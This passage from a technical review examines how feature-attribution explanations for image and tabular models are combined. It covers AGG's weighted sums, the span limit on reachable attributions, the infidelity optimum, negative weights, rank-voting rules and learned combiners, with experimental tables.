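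The answer would matter in practice because fixed weights require much less computation and keep Bhatt and colleagues' bound on sensitivity valid. Popoola and Sheppard, for example, let the user set or optimise one weight for each explanation method, which then applies to everyone in the dataset.

### Choosing between versions of LIME

AGG can also combine several versions of one method, which is useful when nobody knows the best settings. For example, LIME has a penalty that pushes small scores to zero, and the user has to choose the penalty's strength before seeing the explanation. A strong penalty leaves only a few image regions with nonzero scores, which may be too few if the network used most of the image.

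Decker and colleagues ran LIME with no penalty, a medium penalty (0.01) and a strong one (0.1). They combined each setting with two ways of dividing the image, into squares or into about 100 irregular segments that follow its contours, which gave six versions for AGG_opt to weight. They then compared 200 images in which the object filled less than 20% of the picture with 200 in which it filled more than 60%.

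On both networks tested, VGG16 and a vision transformer, the versions of LIME with stronger penalties received significantly more weight when the object was small. In one example, AGG_opt used only the two sparsest explanations. We would expect this if the networks relied mostly on the object, and AGG was not given the object's size. The experiment reports only the weights, not how much more faithful or stable the combined explanation was than the best version of LIME.

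### How many methods, and which

In another experiment, Decker and colleagues added methods one at a time on ResNet18, using 100 images. They started with DeepLIFT and VarGrad and then added Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and saliency, in that order.

| Number of methods | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity (AGG_robust) | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
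| Infidelity (AGG_faith) | 2.69 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

Most of the improvement came with the third method, and nothing changed after the fifth. The third was Guided Backpropagation, the most stable single method on this network, and the last three were all closely related to methods already in the set or to each other. A different order could have moved most of the improvement to another column, so the result doesn't show that any three methods are enough. Averaging over many random orders would separate the effect of the number of methods from the effect of which ones they are.

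They also compared three gradient-based methods (DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and Input×Gradient) with three perturbation-based ones (LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation, which removes one part of the image at a time). The perturbation methods scored patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead of single pixels.

| Base methods | Average sensitivity (AGG_robust) | Infidelity (AGG_faith) |
|---|---|---|
| Three gradient-based | 0.65 | 2.82 |
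| Three perturbation-based | 0.49 | 2.92 |
| All six | 0.46 | 2.76 |

Combining all six methods gave the best result on both metrics, though infidelity was only 2% lower than with the three gradient methods alone. The mixed set also had twice as many methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. A mixed set of three would have been a better test. Still, Decker and colleagues have a good reason to recommend varied methods, because a weakness that all the methods share can carry over into the combination.

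### Running time

AGG_faith took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image with seven methods on an NVIDIA RTX A5000. AGG_robust, which reruns every method on each noisy copy, took 7.5 seconds on ResNet18, 23 on VGG16 and 37 on DenseNet121, and AGG_opt took about a second longer.

Decker and colleagues consider this a minor drawback for critical decisions. Even 40 seconds is usually acceptable for a single loan application or medical scan, but it may not be for each case in a large audit. Explaining 50,000 images on VGG16 would take about 11 hours with AGG_faith and two weeks with AGG_opt.

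### Tests by other researchers

There is little independent evidence about AGG. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* cites it, but compares its own method with LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method Anchor instead. Xu and colleagues didn't test AGG either, though their results support the finding that the plain mean is easy to beat. They hid the image patches that each explanation ranked highest and measured how well ResNet-18 still classified the images, so a lower score means a better explanation. On ImageNet, the best single method scored 0.34 and the plain mean 0.37. On DermaMNIST, the scores were 0.52 and 0.57.

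The most direct test is in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, where Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) used AGG as a baseline for their own method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), which computes the scores directly. They applied AGG to simple mathematical functions, small neural networks trained on solar-flare data, and a large pretrained ResNet with ten ImageNet images, varying the priority of faithfulness relative to robustness in each case. On the ResNet, AGG's explanations covered only a small part of the range of possible trade-offs and were not the best available. AGG took 33 seconds per priority setting on inputs with few features.

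This was a demanding test for AGG, and it differed from the original method in three important ways. The base attributions were three versions of SmoothGrad and three of LIME, a much less varied set than Decker and colleagues recommend. Tadesse and colleagues also measured faithfulness by distance from the model's gradient instead of by infidelity. Finally, their formula gives each base method one weight for all inputs, whereas AGG fits new weights for every prediction. The results therefore show the limits of a fixed weighting of similar methods more clearly than those of AGG.

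## Why a weighted sum cannot leave the span of its inputs

Tadesse and colleagues attribute AGG's narrow range of trade-offs to its base attributions, and the algebra supports this explanation. The base attributions determine which results are possible, and the weights only select one of them. For images, the possible results make up a tiny part of the space of all attributions.

### How small the reachable set is

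The k base attributions form the columns of a matrix Φ with d rows, so every weighted sum of them is Φω for some vector of weights ω. The set of all these sums is the span of the columns, which has at most k dimensions. Weighting and adding these sums again can't leave the span, because the result is still a weighted sum of the original attributions.

Convex weights reach even less. They add up to one, so ω₁ = 1 − ω₂ − … − ωₖ, and the combined attribution is

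φ^ω = φ¹ + ω₂(φ² − φ¹) + … + ωₖ(φᵏ − φ¹)

Only k − 1 weights are free, so the results fill a polytope of at most k − 1 dimensions, such as a segment for two methods or a triangle for three. Statisticians make the same distinction when they combine estimators. *Estimator selection in the Gaussian setting* (2010) describes convex aggregation as a search over the convex hull of the candidates and linear aggregation as a search over their linear span.

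A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 · 224 · 3 = 150,528 input values, so its attributions lie in a 150,528-dimensional space. Seven methods span at most seven of those dimensions, and their convex hull has at most six. A seven-dimensional span captures on average one part in 21,504 of the squared length of a vector pointing in a random direction. That average doesn't apply to good attributions, because researchers design the methods to find what a model relies on, and one very good method among the seven would be enough by itself. The dimension count therefore shows that almost all attributions lie outside the span, but not how much quality is lost as a result.

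The limit applies to the vectors that enter the sum. Dividing an attribution by a positive number doesn't change the span, but taking absolute values can. AGG takes absolute values before summing, so its combined attributions never contain a negative score. For the loan applicant, removing the debt raised the approval score by 0.3, so any non-negative score for debt is wrong by at least 0.3. The infidelity over the three perturbations is therefore at least 0.09/3 = 0.03, whereas convex weights reached 0.0017 when the scores kept their signs.

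### What the limit costs

For infidelity, we can work out the cost exactly. Write Δ = f(x) − f(x − I) for the fall in the output. Expanding the square in the definition gives

INFD(φ) = φᵀAφ − 2φᵀb + E[Δ²], with A = E[IIᵀ] and b = E[IΔ]

A has d rows and d columns and depends only on the perturbations. (It is a different matrix from AGG's M, which has one row per method.) Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives Aφ = b, so the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is

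φ* = A⁻¹b = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Yeh and colleagues derived this closed form. They use Integrated Gradients between x − I and x in place of the fall, which is equivalent because the scores account for the whole fall. If A has no inverse, they use a pseudo-inverse or add a small number to the diagonal. The optimum also depends on the distribution of perturbations, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes an explicit part of the criterion. Changing the distribution can move φ* closer to the span or further from it.

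Substituting b = Aφ* shows how much worse any other attribution is:

INFD(φ) = INFD(φ*) + (φ − φ*)ᵀA(φ − φ*)

The last term is a squared distance from φ*, measured with A. The best weighted sum is the point of the span that is closest to φ* by this measure, in other words its projection:

p = Φ(ΦᵀAΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀAφ*

At the closest point, moving along any of the base attributions no longer reduces the distance, which means that ΦᵀA(φ* − p) = 0. The cross terms then vanish, as in Pythagoras' theorem, and the infidelity of a combination splits into three parts:

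INFD(φ^ω) = INFD(φ*) + (φ* − p)ᵀA(φ* − p) + (φ^ω − p)ᵀA(φ^ω − p)

INFD(φ*) is the error that no attribution can avoid, because one score per feature can't represent everything a model does. Suppose a model's output falls by 1 only if two features are both missing. If the perturbations remove only the first feature, only the second, or both, equally often, the best scores are 1/3 each, which still leaves an infidelity of 1/9.

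The middle term is the error from restricting the combination to the span. It doesn't contain ω, so no choice of weights can reduce it. Only the last term, the distance between the chosen combination and the projection, depends on the weights.

In the earlier example with the target (3, 1, 2), the best convex combination of (4, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) had a loss of 4.2. If the weights can be any numbers, we can match the first two features exactly by solving 4ω₁ + 2ω₂ = 3 and ω₁ + 2ω₂ = 1. The solution is ω₁ = 2/3 and ω₂ = 1/6, which gives (3, 1, 0) and a loss of 4. This loss comes entirely from the third feature, which both methods score as zero. Of the original 4.2, then, 0.2 came from requiring convex weights and 4 came from staying in the span.

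These weights are nonnegative but add up to 5/6 instead of one. The scale factor β, which Decker and colleagues apply to infidelity, can make up for that, since convex weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with β = 5/6 also give (3, 1, 0). But β multiplies every score by the same number, so the third feature's score stays at zero.

How much the span limit raises infidelity also depends on how many different perturbations the metric uses. On a sample of m perturbations, infidelity depends on the attribution only through the m drops in model output that it predicts. If there are as many methods as perturbations, unconstrained weights can usually match every drop exactly, even for a large image. AGG can't do this because it uses 50 perturbations and only seven methods, and an average over all possible masks tests far more than 50 directions.

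Someone who has fitted a combination can check what the span is missing without computing φ*. Half the derivative of infidelity with respect to the scores is

A(φ − φ*) = E[I · (Iᵀφ − Δ)]

With masks, the entry for a pixel is the average prediction error over the masks that cover it, multiplied by how often masks cover it. If the combination consistently underestimates the fall in the model's output when a mask covers one corner of the image, higher scores in that corner would make it more faithful. If this pattern remains with the best possible weights, no weighted sum of the base attributions can supply those scores. The check needs perturbations that weren't used to fit the weights, because errors on a small fitting sample can show patterns by chance.

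### How far existing methods are from the optimum

Yeh and colleagues computed φ* for three image datasets, using perturbations that remove squares of random size and position. They compared it with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, smoothed versions of these three, and KernelSHAP. They left KernelSHAP out of the ImageNet comparison because it gave only noise. The table shows average infidelity over 50 images.

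| Images | Best existing method | Optimum φ* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 (KernelSHAP) | 0.46 | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.78 (KernelSHAP) | 2.27 | 61% |
| ImageNet | 0.15 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.04 | 73% |

Yeh and colleagues multiplied each attribution by its best scale factor before scoring it, so differences in units don't explain the gap. Combining the methods might close part of it, but they didn't try this. On Decker and colleagues' ImageNet networks, AGG_faith lowered infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method. If the gain were similar here, most of the gap would remain with convex weights. This comparison is rough because the networks, perturbations and base methods all differ.

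The optimum has its own drawbacks. Yeh and colleagues needed 20,000 perturbations to estimate it. A small span is an advantage here, since AGG needs only 50 to fit its weights. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues also grouped pixels into 2 by 2 blocks because the matrix took too much memory. The optimum was the most stable attribution they tested on MNIST but the least stable on ImageNet, where its maximum sensitivity was 1.33, compared with 0.41 for smoothed Guided Backpropagation.

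Getting closer to φ* can make an explanation more useful. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people tried to identify from an explanation which half the network used. They were right 88% of the time with the optimal attribution and 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

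This test favoured the optimum because the perturbations removed one half of the image or the other, which is what people had to judge. With only two perturbations, a weighted sum of two sufficiently different methods could have matched the optimum's infidelity. So the experiment supports low infidelity as a goal, but shows little about how much is lost by staying within the span.

### What every combination inherits

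The combination keeps some properties of the base attributions for any data. The table lists each property with the condition it requires on the weights and a short proof. In the proofs, φⁱⱼ is the score that method i gives to feature j.

| If every base attribution ... | ... so does the combination, for | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| scores feature j as zero | any weights | Σ ωᵢ · 0 = 0 |
| gives features j and l equal scores | any weights | Σ ωᵢ(φⁱⱼ − φⁱₗ) = 0 |
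| has the same total T | weights that add up to one | Σ ωᵢT = T |
| has the same error b on feature j | weights that add up to one | Σ ωᵢ(φ*ⱼ + b) = φ*ⱼ + b |
| scores feature j higher than l | convex weights | Σ ωᵢ(φⁱⱼ − φⁱₗ) > 0, as no term is negative and at least one is positive |
| scores feature j between s and t | convex weights | s = Σ ωᵢs ≤ Σ ωᵢφⁱⱼ ≤ Σ ωᵢt = t |

The third row covers completeness, which the combination keeps if all the methods have it with the same baseline and the weights sum to one. The free weights of 2/3 and 1/6 would lose it, because they sum to only five sixths and shrink the total attribution by that factor.

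If every method gives a pixel a score of zero, so does any weighted sum of them, and this is a problem in practice. Input×Gradient gives zero to every black pixel, because the pixel's value is zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does the same, since its formula contains the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ. So does KernelSHAP if "absent" means black, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. A network might tell a 4 from a 9 by the dark gap at the top of the 4, but no weighted sum of these three methods could give the gap a nonzero score. Adding plain saliency would fix this, because it doesn't multiply by the pixel's value.

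The infidelity metric can have the same blind spot. Yeh and colleagues found that A is never invertible for MNIST digits if the perturbations turn pixels black, because pixels that are already black never change. Their scores therefore don't affect infidelity, so an attribution can match the optimum and still miss the gap.

If every method gives two pixels the same score, so does any weighted sum of the methods. Decker and colleagues' perturbation methods, for example, scored patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches in a 224 by 224 image. Every weighted sum of these methods gives all the pixels in a patch the same score. Adding more methods with the same patches could improve the scores but not the resolution.

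Decker and colleagues acknowledge that "any uniform weakness might also compromise the aggregation". If every method overrates a watermark, even by different amounts, then by the last row of the table a convex combination overrates it at least as much as the least affected method does. Optimising the weights can shift them towards that method but can't reduce the overrating below that method's level.

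If every method scores one feature above another, a combination with convex weights keeps that order. But the combination's top feature may be one that no method ranks first. For example, the second feature ranks second in both (1, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 1) but first in their mean, (0.5, 0.8, 0.5). A combination can therefore provide new information about which features matter most overall, even though each feature's score lies within the range of scores the methods gave it.

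### What another method adds

A new method enlarges the span by one dimension if its attribution isn't already a weighted sum of the others. How much this helps depends on where the new dimension points. Let r = φ* − p be the part of the optimum that the current span misses, and let q be the part of the new attribution that lies outside the span (again measured with A). With free weights, adding the method lowers the loss by

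(rᵀAq)² / (qᵀAq)

The loss falls by the squared length of r times the squared cosine of the angle between r and q. A heatmap of pure noise would almost certainly be linearly independent of the other methods, but in a space of 150,528 dimensions it would be nearly perpendicular to r and would barely lower the loss.

The table shows what happens if we include a third attribution alongside (4, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), with the target still (3, 1, 2).

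| Third attribution | Lowest loss, convex weights | Lowest loss, any weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 4 |
| Mean of the other two: (3, 1.5, 0) | 4.2 | 4 |
| Near-copy of the first: (4, 1, 0.1) | 3.96 | 0 |
| Different method: (0, 0, 4) | 0.64 | 0 |

The different method has the highest loss by itself, but it helps the combination most because only it gives the third feature a substantial score. The convex weights are 7/11 for the first method, 0 for the second and 4/11 for the different method.

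The near-copy lowers the convex loss by only 6%. In general, if a new attribution is within δ of an existing one, every convex combination that uses the new attribution is within δ of one that uses the existing one instead. Swapping the two while keeping the weights the same moves the combination by the new attribution's weight times the distance between them, which is at most δ.

With free weights, the solution puts a weight of 20 on the near-copy and about −19.3 on the original, which magnifies the tiny difference between them. This appears to solve the problem completely, but if the 0.1 was noise, the result is mostly noise too. An error of 0.05 in the copy's score for the third feature would change the combined score for that feature by 1.

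Methods with different names often produce nearly the same attributions, and Sarpong and Commey list several cases. One version of LRP equals Input×Gradient on ReLU networks without bias terms. DeepLIFT, with its standard rule, approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between the baseline and the input become small. Such overlap may be one reason the gains in Decker and colleagues' experiment levelled off after the fifth method. Someone choosing base methods could compute q for each candidate on a few inputs to see whether it adds anything to the existing set.

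### Fixed weights and weights for each input

Bhatt and colleagues choose one set of weights for a whole dataset, while AGG chooses new weights for every input. Choosing weights per input lets the same methods produce many more explanation functions, but the explanation for any single input must still lie in the span of the methods' attributions for that input.

Suppose one method returns (1, 0, 0) for each of two inputs and another returns (0, 1, 0) for each, while the ideal attributions are (1, 0, 0) for the first input and (0, 1, 0) for the second. The best fixed weights are 0.5 and 0.5, with a squared error of 0.5 at each input. Weights chosen for each input select the right method both times and have no error. Now suppose the third feature should have had a score of 1 at both inputs. The squared error at each input rises by 1, to 1.5 with fixed weights and 1 with weights chosen for each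 input, because both methods give that feature a score of 0 and so does any weighted sum of them.

The same limit applies across many images. If we join a method's attributions for 500 images into one vector, it has 500 · 150,528, or about 75 million, entries. With seven methods and the same weights for every image, the possible weighted sums span at most 7 dimensions. With separate weights for each image, they span at most 3,500, but the result for each image still lies in a space of at most 7 dimensions.

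Choosing weights for each input therefore helps most when different methods succeed on different inputs. If they all fail on the same feature everywhere, it is better to change the set of methods. Choosing weights for each input also means estimating more numbers from the data. With fixed weights for seven methods, all 500 images help determine the same six numbers, whereas AGG has to determine six numbers for each image from 50 perturbations of it.

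### What negative weights would add

Negative weights let the combination leave the convex hull of its inputs, but not their span. They help when two methods err in the same direction and one errs more than the other. In the same example, (4, 1, 0) and (9, 1, 0) both overrate the first feature, whose target score is 3. With convex weights, adding the second method doesn't help, and the best loss is 5. Weights of 1.2 and −0.2 use the second method to correct the first: 1.2 · 4 − 0.2 · 9 = 3. The combination is then (3, 1, 0), and the loss falls to 4.

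With negative weights, the sum can also contradict the methods where they all agree. For the loan applicant, both attributions, (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), give debt a negative score and time in the job a positive one. Weights of 2.5 and −1.5 give (1.2, 0, −0.2), where debt has no influence and time in the job counts against the applicant. This happens even though the weights add up to one. Even if that combination scored better on infidelity, it would be hard to justify to someone who had seen the two original explanations.

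Free weights can also overfit. Choosing them to minimize infidelity is an ordinary linear regression of the fall in the output on each method's predicted fall. Economists have studied the same problem for decades because they often combine forecasts of one quantity. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) point out in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that loosening the constraints on regression weights never worsens the fit to existing data, but that weights without any constraint can become arbitrarily large.

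Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) found in *Too similar to combine?* that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances. The estimated weights are then very imprecise. Nearly identical attribution methods closely match these conditions.

To see how unreliable the weights can be, take two methods with infidelities of 1 and 1.1 and an average product of errors of 1.04. The formula for two methods, without the restriction to positive weights, gives

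ω₁ = (1.1 − 1.04) / (1 + 1.1 − 2.08) = 3

and ω₂ = −2. The loss is 0.92, which is 8% better than the better method alone. But if a small sample puts the average product at 1.045 instead of 1.04, the formula gives weights of 5.5 and −4.5, and their true loss is 1.045. An error of half a per cent in one number has turned a gain of 8% into a loss of 4.5%. Convex weights would have chosen the better method in both cases, with a loss of 1.

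Zou and colleagues use an earlier result from finance to explain why banning negative weights has this stabilising effect. The ban gives the same weights as an unrestricted calculation in which some of the estimated variances and covariances have been reduced. In the example, lowering the second method's variance from 1.1 to 1.02 and the covariance from 1.04 to 1 gives the convex solution, ω₁ = (1.02 − 1) / (1 + 1.02 − 2) = 1. The constraint works like a correction for the suspiciously high correlation between the two methods.

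Even so, Radchenko and colleagues conclude that always setting negative weights to zero isn't optimal. The right choice depends on the amount of data. Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2007), in *Aggregation for Gaussian regression*, studied how much accuracy is lost by having to estimate the weights from noisy data. For k candidates and m observations, the unavoidable loss with free weights is proportional to k/m. For convex weights it is also proportional to k/m as long as k is at most √m, but beyond that it grows much more slowly, as

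√( ln(1 + k/√m) / m )

Decker and colleagues use seven methods and 50 perturbations, which is just inside the range where the two rates are equal, since √50 ≈ 7.07. With 28 methods, the rate for free weights would rise from 0.14 to 0.56, but the rate for convex weights would rise only to 0.18. These figures leave out constant factors and assume normally distributed noise, so they are only a rough guide for attributions. They suggest that convex weights matter most when combining dozens of methods or parameter settings.

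The theory of free weights is still incomplete. *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* (2026) establishes the best possible rates for convex combinations of estimators that depend linearly on the data. For free weights, it gives matching bounds only under extra conditions on the candidates and leaves the general case open.

One possible compromise is to penalise the weights. Bunea and colleagues allow any weights but add a penalty that grows with the number of candidates used, and prove that this comes close to the best rate for free weights, for convex weights and for picking a single candidate. For AGG_robust, which minimises only average sensitivity, the weights would still have to add up to one, because otherwise the best solution is to set them all to zero, which gives an empty explanation. Decker and colleagues tested only convex weights, so we can't tell from their experiments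 how much a penalised version would gain on new perturbations.

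## Combination rules that are not weighted sums

Instead of giving each method a single weight, some rules combine the methods' scores separately for each feature, and others discard the scores and combine the methods' rankings of the features by voting. Both kinds of rule can produce attributions outside the span of the inputs, and so can Bhatt and colleagues' coordinate-wise walk.

Suppose three methods score an applicant's income, debt and time in the job as (5, 4, 1), (5, 2, 3) and (8, 6, 2). In each vector, the income score is the sum of the other two. Every weighted sum of the three vectors keeps this property, and every vector with this property is a weighted sum of them. We can therefore check whether a result is in the span by adding its last two scores and comparing the total with its income score.

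| Rule | Combined attribution | Debt score plus job score | In the span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (6, 4, 2) | 6 | Yes |
| Median | (5, 4, 2) | 6 | No |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | (4.24, 2.45, 2.45) | 4.9 | No |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | (5.29, 3.18, 1.59) | 4.8 | No |
| Borda count | (6, 2, 1) | 3 | No |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | (0.0492, 0.0481, 0.0479) | 0.0960 | No |
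| Kemeny–Young or Schulze, with 2, 1 and 0 points for the final places | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | No |

Leaving the span helps only if the result gets closer to the attribution we want, and none of these rules guarantees that.

### Rules that treat each feature separately

Rieger and Hansen proposed dividing the mean score of each feature by the methods' disagreement about it:

φⱼ = φ̄ⱼ / (σⱼ + ε)

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores for feature j, and ε is a constant that prevents division by values near zero. A feature gets a lower score if the methods disagree about it, which can reverse a ranking that all the methods share. If two methods return (3, 2) and (9, 2) and ε is 1, the first feature gets 6/(3 + 1) = 1.5 and the second gets 2/(0 + 1) = 2. Any convex combination would rank the first feature higher, because both methods do.

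Rieger and Hansen set ε to ten times the average σ, which keeps the result close to the plain mean. A pixel with twice the average disagreement loses only about 17% compared with a pixel on which all methods agree. This probably explains why the rule scored only 0.5 more than the mean on the Inception network (80.4 against 79.9) and at most 0.1 more on the other four networks. They left the rule out of their attack experiments because the division makes the attack hard to optimise, so we don't know how well it resists manipulation.

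The median takes the middle score for each feature, so one extreme score has little effect. For the scores 0.2, 0.3 and 50, the mean is 16.8 and the median is 0.3. The median of ν, ν and −2ν is ν, whereas the mean is zero, so the feature appears to have no effect. But the median can also lose correct information that only a minority of the methods capture. In the earlier example with the target (3, 1, 2), only the attribution (0, 0, 4) gave the third feature a nonzero score. The median of (4, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 4) is (2, 1, 0), which has a loss of 5, compared with 0.64 for the best convex combination.

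Mahlau and Nolde compared many such rules for a ResNet18 network, using seven base attributions and 2,000 images each from ImageNet and a collection of German traffic signs. They took several formulas from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for choosing which experiment to run next by weighing each option's expected value against its uncertainty. They applied these formulas once to every pixel, without the step-by-step search.

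The most successful formula was the upper confidence bound, φ̄ⱼ + eσⱼ. In Bayesian optimisation, e is usually positive because uncertain options are worth exploring. Mahlau and Nolde set it to −0.5, so disagreement between methods lowers a pixel's score. With two methods, the result is three quarters of the lower score plus one quarter of the higher one. This is like a weighted sum whose weights can switch from pixel to pixel, so the result can lie outside the span of the inputs.

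The insertion score measures how quickly the network recognises the image as pixels appear in order of their scores, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how much of the network's confidence remains as the pixels disappear in that order, so lower is better.

| Rule | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Traffic signs insertion | Traffic signs deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
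| Mean divided by disagreement | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.0304 | 0.6306 | 0.0817 |

Mahlau and Nolde tuned the rules on ImageNet and kept the same settings for the traffic signs, so the traffic signs are the fairer test. On the traffic signs, subtracting half the standard deviation improved insertion by 0.9% and deletion by 1.5%. The median and other percentiles never beat the mean on insertion. The probability of improvement, another formula from Bayesian optimisation, did badly because it pushes scores towards two extremes, while the metrics depend on the order of all the pixels.

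They also added the base attributions one at a time, from best to worst. Adding the fourth, fifth and seventh lowered the insertion score. Subtracting part of the standard deviation from the mean made the drop smaller. The plain mean did better with only a few methods, but the advantage of subtracting grew with the number of methods.

The median and the rules that divide by disagreement or subtract it can produce maps outside the span of the input maps. But like a weighted sum, they give zero to any pixel that every method scores as zero, and they give two pixels the same score if each method does. They therefore can't fill a gap that all the methods share or increase their resolution.

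### Voting on ranks

Voting rules treat each attribution method as a voter that ranks the features. The four rules below differ in how they count the votes.

- The Borda count gives a feature more points the higher it ranks. With d features, first place earns d − 1 points and last place earns 0.
- Reciprocal rank fusion gives a feature 1/(c + r) points for rank r, where c is a constant, often 60.
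- The Kemeny–Young method chooses the order that disagrees least with the voters, counting every pair of features that a voter ranks the other way round.
- The Schulze method starts from the majority's choice between each pair of features. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of victories, each of which is only as strong as its weakest link.

Suppose three of five methods rank the loan features as income, debt, job, and the other two rank them as debt, job, income. The Borda count puts debt first, with 7 points to income's 6, and so does reciprocal rank fusion. But Kemeny–Young and Schulze put income first, because three of the five methods rank it above debt. The choice of voting rule can change which feature appears most important, just as the choice of normalisation can for an average.

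Voting avoids the normalisation problem. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compares rank aggregation with averages that use three different scalings, and notes that rescaling an attribution doesn't change its ranks. But ranks discard the size of the scores. The attributions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) count as the same vote, although the first gives almost all its weight to one feature. Points from a vote also don't add up to the change in the model's output, so voting loses completeness.

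Some methods, such as LIME with a strong penalty, rank only a few features. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), which uses voting rules to rank language models, finds Kemeny–Young more robust to incomplete rankings than choosing the order with the highest total rank correlation. The two approaches are equivalent for complete rankings without ties. Finding the best Kemeny–Young order exactly is impractical for most images because the number of possible orders grows so fast with the number of features.

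None of the four rules reverses an order on which all the methods agree, so if every method ranks a watermark above the dog's face, the combined ranking does too.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* uses its quality weights in such a vote. A feature's score is Σ ωᵢ/rᵢ², where rᵢ is its rank in explanation i and ωᵢ is that explanation's weight. The score is a weighted sum of inverse squared ranks, so it stays in their span but can leave the span of the original attributions.

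The paper recommends this weighted sum over a Condorcet vote, which uses pairwise majorities, after testing both on five predictions from each of five datasets. The weighted sum had a clear advantage only on complexity. Results for stability and faithfulness were mixed, and SHAP alone was more stable than the combined ranking on all five datasets. The complexity advantage must come from ties, because the paper's formula depends only on which rank numbers occur and so gives all complete rankings without ties the same score. It is therefore weak evidence about how easy the explanations are to understand.

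### When voting beats the best single method

Xu and colleagues tested all four voting rules on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, using ImageNet and three medical image sets (blood cells, skin lesions and breast scans). They combined ten attribution methods: saliency, Input×Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Occlusion, feature ablation, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP. They averaged the scores within 14×14-pixel patches, ranked the patches and hid the top 20, which is about 8% of a standard ImageNet input.

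The theory behind these voting rules assumes that each ranking π is a noisy copy of a true ranking π*:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ · d(π, π*))

Here d is the distance between the two rankings and γ sets how quickly larger errors become less likely. If d counts swapped pairs and γ is ln 2, each additional swap halves a ranking's probability. The theory also assumes that the rankings are independent.

Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues use the result of the vote in its place. They combine the top n methods and measure how far each method's ranking is from the combined ranking on every image. They then compare these distances with the noise model using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and choose the smallest n that passes.

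The table compares the votes with the earlier results for the mean on ResNet-18. Lower scores are better, and the best single method scored 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.52 on DermaMNIST.

| Rule | ImageNet, all ten methods | ImageNet, filtered | DermaMNIST, all ten methods | DermaMNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
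| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

None of the four voting rules beat the best single method on ImageNet when they combined all ten methods, but after filtering, all four beat the best single method on both datasets. Xu and colleagues conclude that voting works when the explanations fit the noise model.

However, the filter also selects methods by quality, because it starts from the top of the list. Dropping weak methods could explain much of the improvement, as it did in Mahlau and Nolde's experiment, even if the noise model were irrelevant. Combining the selected methods must also have helped, because the filtered votes beat the best single method. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues could have averaged the same filtered methods, or held votes among the top n for values of n that fail the test.

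The test may not match the noise model either. The model makes each ranking less likely as its distance grows, but there are more rankings at larger distances. With three features and γ = ln 2, one ranking has no swapped pairs and two have one swapped pair, so distances of 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the test compares the distances directly with an exponential curve, as the paper's description suggests, it checks a different assumption. Measuring distances from the vote also makes small sets of methods look more consistent than they are, because each method has a large influence on the vote.

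Results on the other metrics are less consistent. One measures how often the network keeps its original prediction after losing the top patches, and again lower is better. On ImageNet, the best single method scored 0.34 and the filtered votes 0.37 to 0.43. That 0.34 may be a misprint or come from a different method, because in every other ImageNet row this metric is at least 0.06 higher than the accuracy. Xu and colleagues also measured how much the accuracy score worsened after they added noise to the image. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, filtered voting was more robust than the best single method on ImageNet but less robust on DermaMNIST.

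Independence seems to matter less. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models on separate parts of the data to make the models' explanations more independent. Combining these explanations gave no meaningful improvement over combining explanations from models trained on the same data.

### Learned combiners

A combiner can also learn its rule from examples. Mahlau and Nolde tested a Restricted Boltzmann Machine, a small neural network that learns patterns in unlabelled input. With a single output unit, it passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, which pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. The resulting scores can fall outside the span of the inputs, but they rank the pixels in the same order as the weighted sum. The insertion score was slightly better than the mean's on ImageNet (0.3827 against 0.3808) and clearly worse on the traffic signs (0.6312 against 0.6740). Mahlau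 and Nolde had trouble finding good settings and couldn't reproduce the large improvement in deletion that the method's inventors had reported.

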